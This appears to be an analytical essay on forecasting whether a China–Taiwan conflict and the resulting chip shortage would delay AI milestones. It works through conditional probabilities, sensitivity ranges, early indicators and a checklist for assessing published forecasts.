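| Forecasters | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Six superforecasters, July 2021 | Conflict with at least 100 deaths within five years | 14% |
| Metaculus, May 2023 | Invasion by 2030 | 29% |
| Metaculus, May 2023 | Blockade by 2030 | 35% |
| Metaculus, May 2023 | Invasion by 2035 | 40% |
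| Metaculus, May 2023 | Blockade by 2035 | 45% |
| Metaculus, May 2023 | Conflict with at least 100 deaths by 2050 | 68% |

The superforecasters' five years ended without such a conflict, as a 14% forecast would suggest. On Metaculus, the 2023 forecasts for invasion and blockade differed by only five or six points. Specialists see a much wider gap. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* (von Sydow, 2024) describes a 2022 CSIS survey of 64 China experts, in which 52% thought China was likely to use force short of invasion within ten years and only 8% thought an invasion likely.

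Those percentages are shares of experts, not probabilities. If all 64 had put the chance of an invasion at 20%, presumably none would have called it "likely", and the share would have been zero. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treat such shares as probabilities. They average the shares of experts in three other polls who predicted a conflict within a year, get 8%, and suggest that this might imply a 57% risk over ten years.

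Crowds also give different probabilities for the same definition of an invasion. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* reports that Manifold traders gave a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027. Metaculus gave 10% in November 2025. *Formosa*, by McGuire and Ottinger, reports that about 800 forecasters put the chance of an invasion over ten years at 37%, while McGuire's own estimate is 25%. Yet the essay reaches its 0.9% estimate for nuclear war by multiplying the crowd's 37% by McGuire's 50% chance of American intervention and 5% chance of escalation. Using his 25% chance of an invasion would have given 0.6%.

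### Ten steps to 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's essay is the fullest published chain of conditional forecasts that includes a war. It asks whether, by 2043, AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and be deployed at scale. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Developers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
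| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour for the equivalent of one worker | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Depressions do not | 95% |
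| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The war step combines a 40% chance of severe war with a 75% chance that such a war would delay the AI past the deadline. Based on other people's forecasts, they would have put the risk of a Taiwan conflict at around 30% and of a global war at around 10%, but they raised the total because they thought rapid AI progress would give rivals a reason to attack. Even so, the war step has little effect on the result. Removing it raises the product only to 0.6%, while making the $25 step certain raises it to 2.5%.

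Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make almost anything look unlikely. If ten steps each have a true chance of 95%, the chance that all of them happen is 60%, but a cautious forecaster who puts each step at 85% gets 20%. People tend to overestimate the chance that several vividly described events will all happen when they judge them together, but estimating each step separately can lead them to underestimate it.

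Multiplying the probabilities of several steps understates the chance that all of them succeed if a shared cause makes them likely to succeed or fail together. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to develop, and that each of five technical steps has a 90% chance of success if it is easy and 30% if it is hard. Each step then has a 60% chance overall, and multiplying the five chances gives 8%. The correct chance that all five succeed is 30%, because one success suggests that AI is easy and should raise the forecast for the next step to 75%.

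Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipate both problems and concede that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds". They reply that their steps are generic enough to cover any route to the goal, and that their probabilities are conditional. For example, they assume that a world on course for such AI would build chip factories far faster than the world does today. They invite readers to substitute their own probabilities, and predict that few will get above 10%.

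The reply that each probability is conditional on the earlier steps is sound in principle, but it is hard to tell whether the forecasters adjusted enough for those steps having succeeded. Their 40% chance of fast learning, given that somebody has already invented the algorithms, still looks like a forecast that barely takes that invention into account. Readers can't resolve this by substituting their own probabilities, because they may also hedge at every step.

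The deadline is 17 years away, so nobody can score the answer yet. Software has advanced much faster than most forecasters expected, as the results in mathematics show. Raising the probabilities of the first two steps to 90% each increases the product to 1.3%, and raising the $25 step to 60% as well increases it to 5%. The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about costs, robots and factories. A forecast for a threshold that requires only software, such as a test score, should leave out the robots and most of the factory-building, and would be far higher.

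The 75% figure does not easily apply to other deadlines either. A war that delays AI by three years causes it to miss a deadline only if AI would otherwise have arrived in the three years before that deadline.

### A war that is not about AI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected AI progress to make war more likely. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* makes this argument about Taiwan, claiming that if the United States alone had AI that gave it a decisive military advantage, China's best strategy would be to destroy TSMC's factories, which it could do with missiles, without invading.

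*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war could easily come before leaders in either country pay much attention to advanced AI. China wants its army ready for a conflict by 2027, and its leader, Xi Jinping, is in his seventies and would like to take Taiwan in his lifetime. Sherry Hsiao's article for the Council on Foreign Relations supports part of this. It says Beijing's interest in Taiwan does not depend on any economic benefit, and reports that Chinese regulators are considering a ban on domestic companies using foreign chip factories, including TSMC's.

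If most of the risk of war comes from motives like these, AI progress affects that risk less, and the conditional forecast is closer to a causal estimate. The two could still differ if a common cause, such as rivalry, affects both AI progress and the risk of war.

The post also criticises forecasters who leave war out without saying so. It notes that the published forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, do not mention a conflict over Taiwan, and that another scenario has China imposing a blockade only in 2034, in response to American cyberattacks on its AI projects. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* similarly calls for the group to revise its forecast of computing power to allow for the loss of Taiwan's chips.

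A model that leaves out war forecasts only the "no conflict" branch. If the forecast is 50% without conflict and 30% with it, as in the first table, a 5% chance of conflict lowers the overall forecast by one point, but a 37% chance lowers it by seven, to 43%. The correction is smaller for early deadlines because less time remains for a war to start. As the post acknowledges, people who are confident that AI will take off before 2030 have less reason to worry about it.

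## A worked joint forecast of conflict, chip supply and AI capability

A forecast that properly accounts for war has to predict the conflict, the chip shortage and AI progress together. Five probabilities are enough for a simple version. The values below are illustrative, chosen for plausibility and easy arithmetic, and are not estimates.

### Definitions and dates

C, the conflict, must begin in 2027 or 2028. It occurs if China lands at least 1,000 troops on Taiwan's main island, or if Chinese forces, by stopping or threatening ships, cut commercial arrivals at two or more of the five main ports by at least 80% for 30 days. The ports are Kaohsiung, Keelung, Taichung, Taipei and Hualien, the same list as in Manifold's *China blockades Taiwan in 2025?*. That market required only one closed port and confirmation of a "blockade" by a listed source such as Reuters. C requires 30 days because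 a closure of a day or two would barely affect chip production.

An operation counts as C if it empties Taiwan's ports, but not if it only delays a few ships, whatever Beijing calls it. It could be an economic blockade under the guise of maritime safety, which US senator Tammy Duckworth has warned China might impose in 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *Duckworth warns China may opt for economic blockade of Taiwan in 2028* (2026). It could also be a customs quarantine, a milder version that 11 forecasters thought 29% likely by 2030 in will_aldred's question *Will China impose a customs quarantine on Taiwan before the following years?* The same test applies to exercises like the large, unannounced one in early November that AsiaOne's *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026) describes.

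S, the shortage, happens if the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide stays at least 50% below its earlier quarterly peak for three quarters in a row, ending by December 2029. Epoch AI estimates these sales mostly from company revenues and likely prices (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*). Its 90% range for Huawei's 2025 chips runs from 450,000 to 620,000 equivalents of Nvidia's H100. An apparent fall of 10% could therefore be an estimation error, but one of 50% is probably real. The 50% threshold also excludes lulls between chip generations, one of which may have slowed growth in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Even so, when quarterly sales double every nine months, halving them only returns them to their level nine months earlier.

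A, the AI milestone, needs a test that will still work in 2032. METR's time horizon is the obvious candidate, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities are getting harder to measure. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting doublings of the horizon is also unreliable. Fithian (2026) calculates in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

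Event A therefore depends on a sealed set of 20 software projects that an independent panel chooses in 2027. Each project would take one engineer about ten years. A occurs if any AI system completes at least 16 of the 20 without human help by December 2032.

If the capability test were easier, AI might pass it before the conflict began. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the length of tasks AI can complete has recently doubled about every 3.6 months. If METR's May 2026 result of 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% reliability grew at that pace, AI would handle month-long tasks by early 2028, before many of the conflicts in C could begin. It would reach ten-year projects in early 2030, or in 2033 at the older pace of one doubling every seven months.

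If AI passes the test before 2030, the organiser annuls the forecasts of A. A conflict that begins after a shortage doesn't count as C, because it can't have caused the shortage. But a conflict that starts in 2030 could still delay AI, so the forecast of A without C has to allow for one.

### Five inputs and one table

| Input | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| P(C), conflict | 15% |
| P(S\|C), shortage if conflict | 70% |
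| P(S\|not C), shortage if no conflict | 3% |
| P(A\|S), milestone if shortage | 45% |
| P(A\|not S), milestone if no shortage | 70% |

For now, suppose that a conflict affects AI only through chips. The other probabilities follow:

P(S) = 0.15 × 0.70 + 0.85 × 0.03 = 0.1305

P(A\|C) = 0.70 × 0.45 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.525

P(A\|not C) = 0.03 × 0.45 + 0.97 × 0.70 = 0.6925

P(A) = 0.15 × 0.525 + 0.85 × 0.6925 = 0.667

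In 10,000 imagined futures, the outcomes would be:

| | A happens | A does not happen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 788 | 712 | 1,500 |
| No conflict | 5,886 | 2,614 | 8,500 |
| Total | 6,674 | 3,326 | 10,000 |

A conflict raises the chance of a shortage by 67 points, and a shortage lowers the chance of A by 25 points. The gap between the branches is therefore 0.67 × 0.25, or 16.75 points.

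Suppose the panel also separately put P(A) at 75%. This is inconsistent with its other forecasts, whatever the chance of a conflict, because it is above both the 52.5% forecast with a conflict and the 69.25% forecast without one. Even with no chance of a shortage, P(A) would be only 70%. Raising P(A\|S) alone can't fix this, as it would have to be 108%. Raising P(A\|not S) to 79.5% would work, but it would also widen the gap between the conflict and no-conflict forecasts from 17 points to 23. Adding 8.3 points to both P(A\|S) and P(A\|not S) restores coherence without changing that gap.

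The last repair makes sense if the 75% is more recent, because forecasts of AI go out of date quickly. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would complete half the time by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she wrote that this already felt much too conservative. By November the figure was about a working week.

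The overall forecast barely reacts to the risk of war. Doubling P(C) to 30% lowers P(A) only from 66.7% to 64.2%. The correlation between C and A is small as well:

−0.1675 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / (0.667 × 0.333)) = −0.13

This correlation is between the yes-or-no events, not between the hidden scores of a copula. It is close to zero mainly because conflict is unlikely. If an expert thought the link was "moderate" and wrote −0.5, that value, with the same P(C) and P(A), would imply an 11% chance that AI reaches the milestone after a conflict.

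### Relaxing the assumptions

A conflict could also affect AI directly, for example by bringing in military funding. If that added 10 points to the chance of A with or without a shortage, P(A\|C) would rise to 62.5% and the gap would shrink to 7 points. If it added the 10 points only when there was no shortage, because money can't buy chips that nobody is making, P(A\|C) would be 55.5% and the gap 14 points. War could just as well divert staff and electricity from AI, and a 10-point loss in both cases would widen the gap to 27 points. For a war to speed AI up on balance, the direct benefit would have to exceed 17 points. The few traders on *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* thought a net speed-up unlikely.

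When conflict and AI progress share a cause, the gap between the conditional forecasts no longer equals the effect of conflict. Suppose, as in the embargo example, that intense rivalry has a 40% chance. It raises the chance of a conflict to 27%, compared with 7% otherwise, so the overall chance is still 15%. Suppose also that intense rivalry adds 6 points to every forecast of A, through higher spending, and that its absence subtracts 4. The overall chance of A stays at 66.7%, but the conditional forecasts become 55.7% with a conflict and 68.7% without one. That gap is 13 points, but a conflict imposed from outside would still lower the chance of A by 17. Reading the gap as the effect of conflict would understate that effect by more than a fifth.

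Fixing the dates doesn't remove this problem. AI then can't pass the test before the conflict, but rapid AI progress in 2027 could both make the milestone more likely and push Beijing to act. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* gives some reason to think this link is weak.

Averaging the tables of forecasters who disagree can distort the gap as well. Take two people who both think a conflict would lower the chance of A by 17 points. One expects peace and fast AI progress, and the other expects neither:

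| | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Average of their joint tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 5% | 25% | 15% |
| A if conflict | 62.5% | 42.5% | 45.8% |
| A if no conflict | 79.3% | 59.3% | 70.4% |
| Gap | 16.8 points | 16.8 points | 24.6 points |
| A overall | 78.4% | 55.1% | 66.7% |

The gap grows because the second forecaster, who contributes most of the probability in the averaged conflict branch, is pessimistic about AI with or without a conflict. If the forecaster who expected conflict were the optimist about AI, the gap would shrink to 9 points. A panel that averages tables should therefore publish the individual gaps too. It should also publish the spread in P(A), since the estimates behind the 66.7% average differ by 23 points.

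### Which inputs matter most

The table varies one input at a time and holds the others at their original values. The upper figure for conflict is the forecast for 2030 on Metaculus' *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (2023). This is a generous limit because C's deadline is earlier. The other ranges are guesses.

| Input | Range | A overall | A if conflict | Gap (points) |
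|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(C) | 5% to 40% | 68% to 63% | 52.5% | 17 |
| P(S\|C) | 40% to 90% | 68% to 66% | 60% to 48% | 9 to 22 |
| P(S\|not C) | 1% to 10% | 67% to 65% | 52.5% | 17 to 15 |
| P(A\|S) | 20% to 65% | 63% to 69% | 35% to 67% | 34 to 3 |
| P(A\|not S) | 50% to 90% | 49% to 84% | 47% to 59% | 3 to 30 |

Improving the estimate of P(A\|not S) is most useful for forecasting whether AI will reach the milestone, because it moves the answer by 35 points. For forecasting what a conflict would do to AI, the most useful estimate to improve is P(A\|S), which moves P(A\|C) the most and has the least evidence behind it. Better forecasts of war would help with neither question, because the gap doesn't depend on P(C).

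The estimate of P(C) matters a great deal for contingency planning, though. The chance that a conflict happens and AI misses the milestone is 2.4% if P(C) is 5%, and 19% if P(C) is 40%.

These rankings depend on the ranges. Per point of change, P(S\|not C) affects the overall forecast slightly more than P(C) does, because the forecast gives an 85% chance of no conflict. P(S\|not C) looks unimportant here only because a large shortage without a conflict seems unlikely.

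### Early indicators

Forecasters will be able to score P(C) by the end of 2028 whatever happens, but there is only a 15% chance that they can test P(S\|C) and a 13% chance that they can test P(A\|S). The model therefore needs short-term questions that provide indirect evidence about these two conditional probabilities.

Each question should come with a revision rule, which states in advance what the forecast will become after a yes and after a no. Weighted by the chance of each answer, the two revised numbers must average to the current forecast. If they don't, the forecaster already expects to change her mind and should do it now. The rules below are as illustrative as the inputs:

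| Question | Chance of yes | Forecast to revise | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will China's coast guard turn a cargo ship back from a main Taiwanese port by June 2027? | 10% | P(C), 15% | 59% | 10% |
| Will Taiwan's ruling party keep the presidency in 2028? | 50% | P(C), 15% | 20% | 10% |
| Will TSMC's monthly revenue be 30% below its peak for two months in a row by the end of 2027? | 5% | P(S), 13% | 84% | 9% |
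| Will factories outside Taiwan package 10% of AI chips by the end of 2027? | 25% | P(S\|C), 70% | 60% | 73% |
| Will METR's longest time horizon triple between November 2026 and June 2027? | 61% | P(A\|not S), 70% | 80% | 54% |
| Will a new model match a named 2026 model with a quarter of its training computation by the end of 2027? | 50% | P(A\|S), 45% | 55% | 35% |

The first rule assumes that the coast guard would turn a ship back in 40% of futures that lead to a conflict and 5% of the others. By Bayes' theorem, seeing a ship turned back would then raise P(C) to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.0425), or 59%. This is a better signal than military flights, which rise and fall for many reasons. *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) reports 294 Chinese sorties around Taiwan in November, the highest monthly total of 2026 but well below the 402 of November 2025 and the 420 of November 2024.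 *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t* (Yang, 2026) concludes that the autumn surge was probably several overlapping operations, not one coordinated exercise. A sensible rule is to leave P(C) unchanged for any monthly total up to 420.

The election matters because American officials think China may consider force after 2028 if the ruling Democratic Progressive Party wins again, though they think an invasion before 2028 is unlikely (The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026)).

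P(C) should also fall as quiet months pass. If 5 of the 15 percentage points belong to 2027 and nothing happens that year, it should fall to 0.10 / 0.95, or 10.5%. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's recurring question, *Will the People's Liberation Army invade, blockade, or attack the main island*, is useful for regular checks because it looks only six months ahead. A steady risk of 15% over two years is about 4% per half-year. RAND's question also counts other attacks, so its figure should be somewhat higher.

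TSMC's revenue gives the quickest warning of a shortage, since companies listed in Taiwan publish their sales on the 10th of each month (박, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*). But AI chips bring in only about a third of TSMC's revenue (Morgan, 2026, *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*), so if AI chip sales halved and nothing else changed, revenue would fall by about 17%. Ordinary swings are nearly that large. October's record of NT$586.9 billion was 14.7% above September's total, partly because of new iPhones (黃, 2026, *台積電10月營收衝上5,868億元！再創單月歷史新高、年增近6成*). The table therefore uses a 30% threshold, which would miss a milder shortage.

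The METR question uses a ratio because most measurement errors cancel when METR calculates both figures from the same tasks with the same method. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, doubling times changed by less than 10% even when the horizons changed a lot. Over those seven months, the recent pace would multiply the horizon by about four and the older pace by about two. A yes answer should also raise P(A\|S), because faster progress makes A more likely whether or not S happens. Raising only P(A\|not S) to 80% would widen the gap between the two probabilities to 23 points without any new evidence about shortages.

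The last question is the closest available test of P(A\|S), since a world short of chips would have to rely on more efficient algorithms. At Whitfill and colleagues' central estimate of 3.5-fold a year, a fourfold gain takes about 13 months. *Long list of AI questions* includes a more direct question, though nobody could ever resolve it: how much less computation would a dollar buy in the years after an invasion of Taiwan than if there had been no invasion?

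The METR question ranks far above the others by the value of information about A, the measure that McCaslin and colleagues used. The question about training computation ranks near the bottom, so an organiser who chose indicators by this measure alone would drop it, even though it bears most directly on how a conflict would affect AI.

### A checklist for other people's forecasts

- Would two strangers resolve each event the same way? Some traders in Manifold's invasion market seem to have missed its rule on blockades.
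- How many people answered each question, and when? One Metaculus pair on Taiwan's wafer losses had two forecasters.
- Does the overall forecast lie between the two conditional ones? Metaculus's forecast of a war between the United States and China did not.
- Does anyone present the gap between the branches as an effect? The gap in the no-fly-zone market could have reflected the leaders rather than the policy.
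- Which input moves the answer most, and did the forecasters vary it? In Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten steps, the cost of running AI matters far more than war.
- Which of the numbers will anyone be able to score, and by what date? Traders in Manifold's market on war and AI timelines could wait until 2070.
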